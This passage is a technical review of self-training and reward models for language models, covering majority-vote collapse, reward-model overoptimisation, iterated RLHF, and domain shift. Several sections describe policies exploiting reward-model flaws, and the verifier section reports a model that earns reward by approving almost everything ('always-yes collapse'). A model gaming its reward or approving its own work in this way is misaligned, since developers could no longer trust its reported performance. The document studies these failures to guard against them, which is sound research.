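Although the updates agreed closely, training on votes produced a less accurate model than training on true answers. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the same problems in the same order, once with votes and once with true answers. After 20 steps, accuracy on single attempts at MATH-500 had risen by 23.7 points with votes and 26.2 with true answers. The accuracy of the majority answer over 64 attempts had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes and to 84.5% with true answers. Training on votes therefore produced about nine-tenths of the gain from true answers on single attempts, but only about a quarter of it on majority answers.

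Doubling the batch from 256 to 512 problems didn't close the gap at step 10, so errors that failed to cancel within a batch were probably not the cause. But errors from different steps were slightly aligned. Over nine steps, the average cosine between them was 0.030, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.400 for the true gradients. The accumulated error grew roughly as the number of steps to the power 0.59, a little faster than the power 0.54 when the sign of each step's error was randomly reversed.

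The formula for adding vectors also applies across steps, so even an alignment of 0.03 can matter over enough of them. If the alignment stayed constant, the shared part of the error would outweigh the random part after about 33 steps (1/0.03), compared with the 26 steps in the whole run.

### How a shared bias can feed itself

Ding's theory of collapse describes how pushes that cancel at first can stop cancelling. It uses N problems, each with two possible answers, plus and minus. The model's log-odds of answering plus on problem i are

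zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

The parameter uᵢ affects only problem i, while v affects every problem, with a strength set by λ. In a language model, v could represent a preference for short answers or for a particular number.

Let F(z) be the expected push from a vote of three, given earlier as p(1 − p)(2p − 1). With a learning rate η, the log-odds then change at the rate

dzᵢ/dt = (η/N) F(zᵢ) + ηλ² · (average of F over all problems)

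The first term is what the model learns from problem i itself. It is divided by N because a larger pool means fewer visits to each problem. The second term is the effect of v, which accumulates contributions from every problem. This term contains λ² because each problem changes v in proportion to λ, and v then affects each problem in proportion to λ.

Suppose the model gives 60% probability to plus on half the problems and to minus on the other half. The pushes are +0.048 and −0.048, so they cancel and v doesn't change. Now suppose chance variation in sampling shifts every problem's log-odds by 0.1 towards plus. The pushes become +0.058 and −0.037. Their average is about +0.01, which moves the model further towards plus on every problem.

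The bias reinforces itself until the model's confidence in its preferred answers reaches about 79%. Above that level, F decreases as confidence rises, so the same shift produces an average push in the opposite direction and the bias shrinks.

### The critical number of problems

Collapse therefore depends on a race. The model becomes certain about individual problems at a speed proportional to 1/N, while the shared bias grows at a speed that doesn't depend on N. A larger pool keeps the problems undecided for longer and gives the bias more time to grow. The number of problems above which the bias wins is approximately

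N_c = ln(1/δ) / (λ² G), where G = ln[ F* / F(a) ]

- δ is the size of the initial bias, which comes from sampling noise. Only its logarithm matters because the bias grows exponentially.
- λ is the strength of the shared parameter. Doubling it cuts the critical number to roughly a quarter.
- a is the model's initial confidence, expressed as log-odds, and F(a) is the push at that confidence.
- F* is the largest possible push, about 0.096, which occurs at 79% confidence. G therefore measures how much the bias can grow before the problems are settled.

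Ding's simulations suggest a numerator of about 2.64. With that value and λ = 0.1, the critical number is about 380 problems for a model that starts with 60% confidence and about 10,000 for one that starts with 75%. A model that starts with 80% confidence has no critical number, because the bias shrinks from the start.

The simulations included random sampling, real votes and small batches, and the initial vote was right on 80% of problems. Above the critical number, the self-assigned reward rose to 0.999 while accuracy fell to 50%, because every problem ended up with the same answer. Reducing λ from 0.28 to 0.035 raised the critical number 96-fold, from 60 to 5,750. The λ² effect alone would have raised it 64-fold, and Ding attributes the difference to a smaller λ also reducing the initial bias. Increasing the batch from 8 to 128 problems only raised the critical number from 355 to 765.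 Models that started above 79% confidence never changed an answer, even with ten times as much training.

Sharing parameters can also protect a model from collapse. If growing more certain about one problem makes the model more certain of its existing answers to others, its answers settle sooner. When Ding made this effect strong enough, no run collapsed with up to 32,768 problems.

### Testing the theory on a small network

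Ding also trained a small Transformer, the kind of network used in language models, to decide whether the first three of six digits have a larger sum than the last three. It trained briefly on labelled examples and then only on its own majority votes.

One version calculated a score for the digits and subtracted the score for the same digits with the two halves swapped. The subtraction cancels any change that adds the same amount to every score, which removes the shared bias. None of this version's 168 runs collapsed, but when Ding added a strong shared bias back, 335 of 336 runs did. This is good causal evidence that, in this network, collapse onto a single answer requires a shared direction.

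The ordinary version became less stable as the pool of problems grew. In one setting, none of six runs collapsed with 16 problems, while all six did with 512 or more.

Predicting which runs would collapse was much harder. Ding measured each network before self-training and used the theory to simulate what would happen. The average predicted probability of collapse was 46%, but 71% of runs collapsed. The simulations predicted the majority outcome correctly for 71% of the combinations of network, settings and pool size, slightly worse than the 73% from always predicting collapse. They were better at ranking risk. A run that collapsed had a higher predicted probability of collapse than a stable one about 87% of the time.

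The theory predicted almost no growth in one network's shared bias, yet 17 of its 42 runs collapsed. The theory assumes that the connections between problems stay fixed, but they change as a network learns. In one case, the protective effect fell to about a sixth of its initial strength within the first pass through the data. But the connections changed much less in the ordinary networks, so this doesn't explain all the errors.

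Preventing one shared bias did not prevent others. Ding added a bonus for using plus and minus equally often. A large enough bonus stopped the network from giving the same answer every time, but accuracy still fell to chance because the network had learned an arbitrary rule that divided the inputs evenly.

### Batch size and pool size

In both theories, pushes from different problems largely cancel at the start. Wilson and colleagues then vary the number of problems in one update, while Ding varies the number in the whole pool.

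He, Zuo and colleagues varied the pool size but kept every run at 600 steps with 32 problems per step, or 19,200 visits in total. The model visited each problem 600 times in a pool of 32, about 38 times in a pool of 512, and about once in a pool of 16,384. On Ding's account, training collapsed on the larger pools because their problems stayed undecided for much longer.

A larger batch should still help, because it averages out more of the errors and leaves a smaller initial bias. But the bias then grows exponentially, so reducing it at the start only slightly delays when it becomes large. This would explain how more inputs can improve each update and still make a long run less stable.

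Wilson and colleagues recommend fresh, varied problems and warn that errors may accumulate if a model keeps returning to the same ones. This seems to conflict with the stable runs of He, Zuo and colleagues, which reused the same few problems hundreds of times, but the two groups are probably describing different kinds of damage. Repeating a wrong vote can make the model's answer to that problem permanently wrong without harming its other answers. A large pool of fresh problems avoids this, but gives a shared bias more time to spread to all of them.

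The evidence for cancellation within an update comes from real language models, though only on mathematics and mostly before training. The race has been shown only in a simplified model and a small network. Ding didn't test a pretrained language model, so the claim that the same race makes language models collapse is an inference. Errors from different steps align slightly, which is consistent with a growing shared bias, but Wilson and colleagues stopped after 26 steps, whereas He, Zuo and colleagues' most stable run took about 1,000 steps to collapse.

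A direct test of Ding's explanation would repeat the step-by-step gradient measurements on one language model with pools of 32 and 512 problems, continuing until training on the larger pool collapsed. If the explanation is right, errors from successive steps should become more strongly aligned in the larger pool before accuracy falls.

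## What happens when a policy is trained hard against an imperfect reward model?

A separate reward model adds outside evidence about what people want, so it can correct a policy that is confidently wrong. But the reward model also makes mistakes, and training a policy to maximise the reward model's score eventually leads to overoptimisation.

### Why the highest score is often too high

An output can score well because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and the highest-scoring of many samples usually scores well for both reasons. Suppose each score is the output's true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If a developer keeps the highest-scoring of 16 outputs, its score averages 2.50, of which 1.25 is true quality and 1.25 is error.

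The share of the highest-scoring output's score that reflects real quality is σ_q² / (σ_q² + σ_e²), where σ_q and σ_e are the standard deviations of quality and error. When the two are equal, the share is 50%, and halving σ_e raises it to 80%.

Selection still helps in this example, because true quality keeps rising with the number of samples. It does harm when the reward model makes its largest errors on bad outputs. Suppose one output in 1,000 is very bad, with a true quality of −3, but has some feature that always gives it the top score. The table gives averages for the winning output.

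| Samples per input | Score, ordinary errors | True quality, ordinary errors | True quality, with the rare flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.18 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.32 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | −1.05 |

With 1,000 samples, the flawed output wins 63% of the time. Yet the flaw would barely change the reward model's accuracy in a test on ordinary outputs, because they rarely trigger it. The wrong-language translations that received high rewards were errors of this kind.

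Reinforcement learning can exploit a flaw in the reward model more thoroughly than one round of selection can, because each rewarded example makes the next one more likely. Adding inputs doesn't average out an error that they all share.

### Measuring the rise and fall

Finding the point where true quality starts to fall would take a great many human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) avoided this by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its choices, trained the policy against a proxy, and measured the result with the gold model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the gold model is usually much larger than the proxies, to mimic how human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully.

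Gao, Schulman and Hilton fitted the change in the gold score with two curves. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting model. Then

best-of-n selection: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes how quickly quality improves at first, and β describes how strongly the reward model's errors reduce the gain. Each method has its own fitted values.

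On the first curve, with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain is 0.8 at d = 1, peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, falls back to 0.8 at d = 4 and reaches zero at d = 5. Any further optimisation leaves the policy worse than the starting model. The peak is at d = α/(2β), always halfway to the point where the gain returns to zero. Halving β to 0.1 would move the peak to d = 5 and double its height to 2.5.

For best-of-n selection, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. In this example, reaching the peak takes about 1,400 samples per input. Losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion, so a developer would run out of computing power before that happened. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, since each update can move the policy further.

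Larger proxies and more training judgements reduced overoptimisation. A KL penalty mostly acted like stopping earlier, and it didn't raise the gold score reached at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning requires much more divergence than best-of-n selection for the same gain, so knowing a safe value of d for one method doesn't help much in choosing one for the other.

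More recent reward models show the same rise and fall. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, used reward models to pick the best of up to 244 answers, then scored the winners with a separate reward model. With their baseline reward models, quality began to fall above a KL divergence of about 3, or roughly 54 samples. Their own model, GRAM, showed no such decline in that range. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *GRAM-R²*, avoided relying on a gold model by using a programming benchmark with known correct results. An eight-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward chose worse programs as the number of candidates grew towards 30.

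### Four rounds of fresh judgements

An obvious remedy is to collect new judgements on the policy's current outputs, retrain the reward model and repeat. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They used a policy with 410 million parameters, proxy reward models with 70 or 160 million parameters, and a gold model with seven billion. In each round, the policy generated two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model labelled the better one. They trained a proxy with these labels, then trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps.

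After one round of judgements, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive at high divergence with every method of combining judgements, if each round's policy restarted from the original fine-tuned model. Improvement slowed after three rounds, and slight overoptimisation remained.

Training the proxy on all the judgements so far worked best, partly because this gave it more data. By the fourth round, it had four times as many judgements as the first proxy. But a proxy trained on only the latest 1,000 judgements also did much better than the first, with no more data, so using fresh judgements must have helped too.

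Wolf and colleagues also tried combining the proxies from different rounds by averaging either their scores or their parameters. With the smaller proxies, neither method was clearly better than using the latest proxy alone. With the larger proxies, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score came close to training on all the judgements.

Starting each new round from the original fine-tuned model was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Moving the starting point only part of the way towards the latest policy gave steady improvement but couldn't rescue the worst runs. A better reward model therefore doesn't always repair a policy that has already learned to exploit a worse one.

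### How a frozen reward model goes stale

A reward model learns from outputs written by an earlier version of the policy. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2024) cites an earlier project in which reward-driven training more than doubled the average length of the answers, so the reward model ended up judging text quite unlike its training examples.

Singhal, Lambert and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in *D2PO* on tasks where a program can calculate the true reward. One task was to write a short passage containing as many of 30 common words as possible. They trained a reward model on 50,000 judged pairs, froze it, and then checked its choices on pairs of new outputs. On most tasks its accuracy fell as the policy changed, sometimes to about 50%, no better than chance.

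Much of the fall in ranking accuracy was probably due to the reward model being out of date, because one that received new labels stayed well above chance during the same kind of training. Some of the fall might also have occurred because later pairs are harder to rank when both outputs have improved.

Their method for keeping the reward model current is a loop:

1. The policy writes pairs of outputs, the reward model picks the winners, and DPO trains the policy on these choices.
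2. At intervals, an outside judge labels a small number of the pairs, usually those on which the reward model's two scores are closest.
3. The reward model trains on the outside labels, and the policy trains on them too. The loop then returns to step 1.

Each task used 1,600 initial labels and between 1,000 and 4,000 new ones, while the reward model labelled 16,000 to 64,000 pairs. On the word-collecting task, D2PO needed about 100 new labels to reach the same reward that online DPO without a reward model reached with 300. The exact reward is doubtful, because Singhal and colleagues report about 35 on a task with a stated maximum of 30. On arithmetic, D2PO did not clearly reduce the number of new labels needed.

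They also tested D2PO on general chat, with 500 new labels from GPT-4, which cost $60 per run. It earned more reward than the alternatives but did not consistently improve AlpacaEval 2.0 results. None of the new labels in these experiments came from people, whose judgements would probably be noisier and more expensive.

### Refreshing a reward model without new labels

Lang and colleagues retrained the reward model on the policy's outputs without asking anyone to judge them. The more successful of their two versions samples ten answers to each instruction and groups those that mean the same thing. If the largest group contains a big enough share of the answers, its highest-scoring answer is labelled as preferred and a random answer from another group as rejected. They add these pairs to the original human judgements, retrain the reward model on both, and use it to train the policy again from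 the beginning.

This is a majority vote applied to the reward model's training data. It makes most sense for questions with one right answer, and less for requests such as how to organise clothes drawers, where several answers may be equally good. When human judges compared the results with an older OpenAI model's answers on 805 instructions, the win rate rose from 55.1% with ordinary PPO to 57.4%, a difference small enough that it could easily be chance.

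Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, take the labels from the reward model's own scores. Their method, SAVE, adds a second output to the reward model, V(x), which estimates the average score of the current policy's answers to prompt x. Each answer y then has an advantage

a = R(x, y) − V(x)

where R is the reward model's score. Answers with a positive advantage count as good and the others as bad. SAVE drops answers too close to the average, keeping only those for which σ(|a|) is at least a threshold that falls to 0.5 during training.

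Suppose V(x) is 2.0 and three answers score 3.5, 2.1 and 0.8. Their advantages are +1.5, +0.1 and −1.2, which give σ(|a|) values of 0.82, 0.52 and 0.77. With a threshold of 0.6, SAVE drops the second answer, then trains the reward model to score the first further above the average and the third further below it.

The table gives average accuracy on six tests of reward models. The policy that supplied the answers was either Qwen2.5-3B or the stronger Qwen3-4B.

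| Reward model | Qwen2.5-3B answers | Qwen3-4B answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 76.0 | 76.0 |
| More training on existing labelled pairs | 76.4 | 76.4 |
| Highest-scoring answer preferred to the lowest | 76.0 | 76.1 |
| Plain group average instead of V(x) | 69.0 | 68.6 |
| SAVE | 76.7 | 77.3 |

SAVE's gain is modest, and much smaller than the loss from using the plain group average. This is surprising, because SAVE trains V(x) to predict the same average. A reward model that learns from its own scores seems sensitive to small changes in the method.

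Pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest had almost no benefit. Wang, Wu and colleagues point out that both answers may be right or both wrong, and the reward model then learns to exaggerate a superficial difference between them.

The improved reward model did help a new policy. Ordinary GRPO training with the original reward model lowered Qwen3-4B's win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, from 31.9% to 30.2%. With the improved reward model, the win rate rose to 33.9%. But an AI model judged these answers, with no human evaluation.

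Of the three methods, only D2PO brings in evidence that can directly contradict the reward model. RLP (the method of Lang and colleagues) and SAVE may help the reward model apply what it has already learned to new outputs, but if it is confidently wrong about a whole type of output, neither method is likely to reveal the error.

### Reward models trained on their own labels

The same risk arises when developers use self-training to build the reward model itself. In *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) train a reward model on a small set of judged pairs and use it to label a much larger set of unjudged pairs. Their method, SSRM, keeps only the labels the model gives a probability of at least 0.8, trains on these and the original judgements, and repeats the process.

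The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench, where a model chooses the better of two answers. Of the full dataset of about 700,000 pairs, Gemma started with labels for a quarter and Llama for a sixteenth. PairRM was already a reward model, so it received no new human labels.

| Model | Labelled pairs | Before self-training | After three rounds | With all the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 175,000 | 52.4 | 62.5 | 65.8 |
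| Llama 3 8B | 43,750 | 68.8 | 84.2 | 86.2 |
| PairRM, 0.4B | none added | 58.0 | 70.1 | not tested |

Self-training gave Llama 88% of the benefit that the missing labels would have provided, and Gemma 76%. This greatly reduces the number of judgements needed, but the unjudged pairs came from the same collection as the judged ones, and their answers were already written.

The averages don't show that PairRM's accuracy fell from 53.3% to 43.0%, worse than guessing, on "Chat Hard", a category designed to mislead reward models. He and colleagues attribute falls in this category to length, because the better answers tend to be longer in the ordinary chat category and shorter in Chat Hard. Training on its own choices can strengthen a reward model's bias towards long answers.

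A confidence threshold removes uncertain labels. If the probabilities are accurate, on average no more than 20% of the labels kept at a threshold of 0.8 should be wrong. But if the model gives 95% probability to the longer answer whenever two answers are hard to compare, its wrong labels pass the threshold and become training data. Gemma's probabilities became more accurate overall, which suggests that its gains reflect more than growing confidence. He and colleagues still warn that a weak initial model can spread its errors through later rounds.

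GRAM uses pairs of answers that people have not judged, without labelling them. Wang, Gan and colleagues first train the model to write both answers to a prompt, which teaches it how answers relate to questions. They then train it on human judgements of which answer is better. This procedure avoids the self-training loop because it never uses the model's own preferences as labels.

An eight-billion-parameter GRAM model scored 85.1% on RewardBench, compared with 80.0% for a similar model trained on the same judgements without the first stage. GRAM also softens its training labels slightly, but that change alone added only 0.7 points. Adapting GRAM to judge summaries with 3,000 labelled pairs gave 75.6% accuracy, close to the 77.8% from training a reward model on all 92,000.

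Its successor, GRAM-R², does train on its own labels. The reward model chooses the better answer in an unlabelled pair, and a second model writes an explanation of the choice, which is added to the training example. To limit errors, Wang, Mu and colleagues take a majority vote over several predictions, drop labels below a confidence threshold, and reject badly formed explanations. But because the second model justifies whatever label it is given, it can also write a convincing explanation for the wrong answer.

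The eight-billion-parameter version scored 85.7% on RM-Bench, another test of reward models, compared with 79.2% for a generative reward model trained on the same labelled preferences. It is unclear how much of this gain came from self-training. GRAM-R² was trained on a million labelled pairs with added explanations before any of its 1.5 million unlabelled pairs, and most of the improvement came within the first 1.5 million pairs, counting both kinds.

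### Learned verifiers for tasks without a checker

Few programs can check whether a reply follows a complicated request, but a language model can act as a verifier and estimate whether it does. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) breaks each request into a checklist and has the verifier check one item at a time. If a user wants exactly three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel", a reply that meets two of the three requirements earns a reward of 2/3.

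If the verifier's mistakes on different checklist items are independent, averaging over K items reduces the variance of the reward to at most 1/(4K). Independence is a strong assumption, because a persuasive but wrong reply may mislead the verifier on every item. The checklist also gives some reward to partly correct replies, which a strict pass-or-fail test would not.

They tested the method on instructions that a program can check, so they could measure the verifier's errors. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model with GRPO, using checklists written by DeepSeek-R1 and verifiers with 20 or 120 billion parameters. They used IFEval to measure how well the model followed instructions and MATH-500 to check whether it had lost ability elsewhere.

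| Training | IFEval | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.9 | 87.6 |
| Imitating outputs from the 120B model | 81.9 | 83.6 |
| Rewards from the 20B verifier | 84.2 | 89.6 |
| Rewards from the 120B verifier | 85.0 | 90.2 |
| Rewards from the exact checker | 88.9 | 87.8 |

The learned reward achieved about three-quarters of the exact checker's gain on IFEval. It also did better than demonstrations from the larger model, and those demonstrations lowered the mathematics score. This compares the two routes directly, but only for one starting model and one kind of task.

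The 20-billion-parameter verifier was unreliable. When it judged whole replies, it accepted only 48% of the correct ones. With a checklist, it accepted 87% of the satisfied requirements, but also 28% of the unsatisfied ones. With this verifier, the checklist raised the policy's IFEval score from 80.8 to 84.2. With the larger verifier, judging whole replies led to a slightly higher score than using the checklist (85.6 compared with 85.0).

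The quality of the checklist also mattered. After 200 steps with the smaller verifier, checklists written by the starting policy gave a score of 75.1, compared with 82.4 for those written by DeepSeek-R1.

Self-verification was much less successful. When the starting policy served as the verifier, IFEval didn't improve. When the policy and verifier shared parameters, so training also changed the verifier, the score fell from 73.9 to 55.1 in 400 steps. A policy with a separate verifier can earn more reward only by changing its replies, but a shared model can also earn it by approving almost everything, which Dash and colleagues call "always-yes collapse".

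The repair trains the model to judge replies, using correctly labelled examples and its own confident verdicts on recent replies. It also takes several votes on each item and penalises approvals of replies that failed the checklist. With the best settings, the IFEval score rose to 77.0. But those runs lasted only 100 steps, so they don't show that the repair would prevent collapse over the 400 steps of the failed run.

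The repair also depends on labelled examples from outside the model. The translation model in *SSR-Zero* judged its own outputs and improved without such examples, so sharing parameters between the policy and the reward model doesn't always cause collapse. For open-ended instructions, though, the largest gains so far have come from separate, much larger verifiers, which still make mistakes that a policy could learn to exploit in longer training.

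## What happens when the unlabelled inputs differ from the labelled ones?

Developers collect unlabelled inputs wherever they are plentiful, so the input pool may differ from the data behind the reward model and the policy. Suppose a developer wants to translate patients' letters to a hospital. The reward model learned from ratings of translated news, the starting policy learned from parliamentary debates, and the pool consists of medical leaflets. This creates three mismatches:

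- The pool differs from the reward model's training inputs. The reward model may misjudge translations of leaflets, and training will then reinforce its mistakes.
- The pool differs from the policy's training inputs. The policy may rarely translate a leaflet well, which leaves the reward little to select. In self-training, more of the pseudo-labels will be wrong.
- The pool differs from the inputs met in use. The policy may get better at leaflets but not at letters, even with a perfect reward.

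Adding more leaflets reduces the error from having too few inputs, but it fixes none of these problems.

### An average that hides a failure

Suppose a reward model compares one good and one bad output for each input in a pool. It ranks them correctly 80% of the time on 70% of the inputs and 45% of the time on the rest, so its average accuracy is 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 45% = 69.5%. That looks usable, since InstructGPT's reward models predicted held-out labellers' choices 69.6% of the time.

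Now suppose the policy writes two outputs per input and trains on the higher-scoring one. If it writes a good output with probability p, and the reward model ranks a mixed pair correctly with probability a, one round changes p by

p(1 − p)(2a − 1)

The change is positive only if a is above 50%. The table shows how a policy that starts at p = 50% everywhere would change, assuming that it learns the selected outputs perfectly, that a stays fixed, and that the two parts of the pool don't affect each other.

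| Rounds | Good outputs, 70% of pool | Good outputs, other 30% | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 65.0% | 47.5% | 59.8% |
| 3 | 88.7% | 42.5% | 74.9% |
| 6 | 99.1% | 35.3% | 79.9% |
| 10 | 100.0% | 26.7% | 78.0% |

The damage does not show in the average for six rounds, after which the average starts to fall. If the reward model had been 69.5% accurate on every input, the whole pool would have reached 99% after ten rounds. Leaving out the misjudged inputs would have given an average of 85%, because the policy would have stayed at 50% on them. A real network uses the same parameters for both parts of the pool, so improvements on one part and errors on the other could each spread.

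### Reward models on unfamiliar inputs

The accuracy of real reward models also varies widely between kinds of input. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested them mostly on previously unused questions from real users. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench, partly because they had to pick the best of four answers instead of two. One model with 27 billion parameters averaged 76.7%, but its scores ranged from 95.8% on safety to 37.2% on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u". Guessing would score 25%, so the model's reward on precise instructions is weak but not reversed.

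Reward models also perform poorly when the prompt changes what counts as a good answer. For *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) wrote prompts that each suit one of four answers, such as a formal legal definition of armed robbery or an explanation for teenagers. Across 24 reward models, the highest accuracies were 70.0% on pairs and 49.3% when choosing among all four.

A reward model's accuracy can fall to chance. In *Rewarding DINO* (2026), the accuracy on pairs of a robot reward model trained on opening a drawer but not on closing one fell from 93% to 51%. Much of the drop came from random movements, which almost never earned any true reward.

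A policy can still improve when the unlabelled prompts differ from the labelled ones. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared separate reward models with the scores implied by a DPO policy. The two were about equally accurate on familiar data, but on unfamiliar data the separate reward model was more accurate in more than 90% of the comparisons. They then ran two more rounds of DPO on a different set of prompts from the one used to train the reward model. The policy's win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the separate reward model and to 11.1% with the implied scores.

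Malik and colleagues trained a policy with PPO using 17 different reward models. Its average score on nine benchmarks started at 54.1, and most decent reward models raised it to about 60. The results were much worse when the reward model had been trained on different prompts from the policy, and worse still when the two started from different models. Some of these mismatched reward models had top scores on RewardBench 2, so a public benchmark is a poor substitute for a test on the developer's own unlabelled inputs. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were correlated with worse policies after training.

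A fairly small number of new judgements can recover some of the accuracy lost on unfamiliar inputs. Zouhar, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains*, collected about 25,000 expert judgements of biomedical translations. On these translations, COMET and similar metrics, which had learned mainly from ratings of news and other general text, lost much of their advantage over simple word matching. Retraining COMET with 1,000 biomedical judgements raised its correlation with the experts from 0.287 to 0.313, and using 6,000 raised it to 0.328. COMET was still the best metric they tested on biomedical text, so a developer with no better option might reasonably use it there.

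### Unlabelled images from the wrong classes

When the unlabelled inputs differ from the policy's training data, self-training can be worse than ignoring them. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (Oliver, Odena and colleagues, 2018) began by testing several methods on CIFAR-10 with unlabelled images from the same ten classes as the 4,000 labelled ones. Pseudo-labelling cut the error from 20.3% to 17.8%, and the best method cut it to 13.1%.

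Oliver and colleagues then trained a network to recognise six kinds of animal, using 400 labelled images of each and unlabelled images from four classes. They varied how many of those four classes were among the six animals. The network performed worse as the overlap shrank, and with enough mismatch it could do worse than it would have without the unlabelled images.

With pseudo-labels, this happens because the network can only label a photograph of a lorry as one of the six animals, so every possible label is wrong. A language model is in a similar position when it votes among its own answers to problems it can't solve.

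Oliver and colleagues kept the training settings fixed and note that retuning them might have reduced the harm. *RealMix* (2019) later introduced a method that beat training on the labelled images alone even when the unlabelled images were very different from them, so the harm depends on the method as well as the data.

### A large shift taken in small steps

Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, found that self-training can survive a large shift if the pool contains intermediate cases. In one experiment, a network learned to classify gender from 2,000 labelled school portraits taken between 1905 and 1935. It was 98% accurate on other portraits from those years, but only 75% accurate on portraits from 1969 to 1973. Kumar and colleagues had 14,000 unlabelled portraits from the years between and used them in order:

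1. The network labels the portraits from the next period.
2. It drops the 10% of labels in which it has least confidence and trains on the rest.
3. The newly trained network moves on to the following period, until it reaches the target years.

They ran a similar test on handwritten digits, rotating the labelled images by 0 to 5 degrees and the target images by 55 to 60. The table gives accuracy on the target images.

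| Training | Portraits | Rotated digits |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 75.3% | 31.9% |
| Self-training on the target images | 76.9% | 33.0% |
| Self-training on all unlabelled images together | 78.9% | 38.0% |
| Self-training in order | 83.8% | 87.9% |

Pooling all the unlabelled images helped much less than using them in order of increasing tilt. A network that can read upright digits will label most slightly tilted ones correctly, and after learning from those it can handle a little more tilt. If it starts with all the angles at once, many of its first labels are wrong.

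Each intermediate input must itself fall between the labelled inputs and the target ones. When Kumar and colleagues gradually increased the share of steeply rotated digits in a set of nearly upright ones, accuracy was only 33.5%, about the same as with the target images alone. The average rotation changed slowly, but each new image was still far from any the network could classify.

Their theorem, for simple linear classifiers, bounds the loss after one step:

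new loss ≤ [ 2/(1 − ρR) ] · old loss + α* + sampling error

Here ρ is the furthest any input moves in one step, 1/R is the margin (the distance the classifier tries to keep between its boundary and the data), and α* is the lowest loss any available classifier can reach on the new inputs. If inputs move by half the margin, ρR is 0.5 and the old loss can grow fourfold. Over several steps the bound grows exponentially, and Kumar and colleagues construct a case in which the loss does too, so small steps make success possible but don't guarantee it.

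Regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its labels too closely, was also essential. In a separate run on the digits, accuracy was 83.8% with dropout and a related technique, but 45.8% without them. Without regularisation, training a network on its own labels changes it little when its predictions already match them.

### Extra sentences that needed filtering and matching

Yoo and Lee (2024) found in *QE-EBM* that extra source sentences could make translation worse even when they came from the same collections as the labelled ones. They trained a translation model with 610 million parameters on a fifth of the available sentence pairs, and used COMET-Kiwi, a quality estimation model, as a reward on the source sentences from the whole collection. The gradient of the score passes directly from COMET-Kiwi into the translation model, so the reward carries more information than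 a single number.

They tried two remedies. Filtering kept only the labelled pairs with high COMET-Kiwi scores, and matching paired each labelled batch with the most similar unlabelled sentences. The table gives averages over German, Chinese, Bengali and Marathi, with the quality estimation model either frozen or updated during training.

| Sentences scored by the reward | Frozen, BLEU | Frozen, XCOMET | Updated, BLEU | Updated, XCOMET |
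|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled sentences only | 14.20 | 60.09 | 14.49 | 60.23 |
| Extra sentences added | 13.81 | 59.45 | 14.36 | 59.77 |
| Extra sentences, with filtering and matching | 14.04 | 60.92 | 14.47 | 60.86 |

With the remedies, XCOMET rose above the level reached without the extra sentences, but BLEU stayed slightly below. Yoo and Lee didn't try filtering without the extra sentences in these runs, so some of the XCOMET gain may have come from cleaner labelled pairs. The same extra sentences slightly improved every metric with two ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms, though the results were still worse than supervised training. The experiment is therefore better evidence that labelled and unlabelled batches can interfere with each other than that a change of domain does harm.

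### Back-translation and text that is already a translation

Back-translation trains a system on machine-made source sentences, but its users submit text that people wrote in the source language. Edunov, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *On The Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems Trained With Back-Translation*, investigated whether this mismatch makes the gains illusory. Many test sets mix sentences written in the source language with translations from the target language. The table gives BLEU scores before and after adding back-translated data.

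| Direction | Source written naturally | Source already a translation |
|---|---|---|
| English to German | 33.7 → 32.3 | 31.3 → 38.9 |
| German to English | 40.3 → 38.6 | 43.0 → 48.7 |
| English to Russian | 31.3 → 31.9 | 40.5 → 50.6 |
| Russian to English | 43.8 → 41.2 | 31.8 → 40.3 |

Professional translators preferred the output of the back-translation system in all four directions, for both natural and translated source sentences, although by BLEU back-translation seems to help only with inputs like those it trained on. Edunov and colleagues also had translators produce a translated version of each natural source sentence. Switching to that version raised scores by similar amounts with and without back-translation, so the back-translation system had no special advantage on translated input.

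The better explanation is that when the source is natural, the reference is a human translation, which tends to be simpler and more standardised than ordinary writing. Back-translation makes a system's output more fluent, but fluent wording that differs from the reference doesn't raise the BLEU score.

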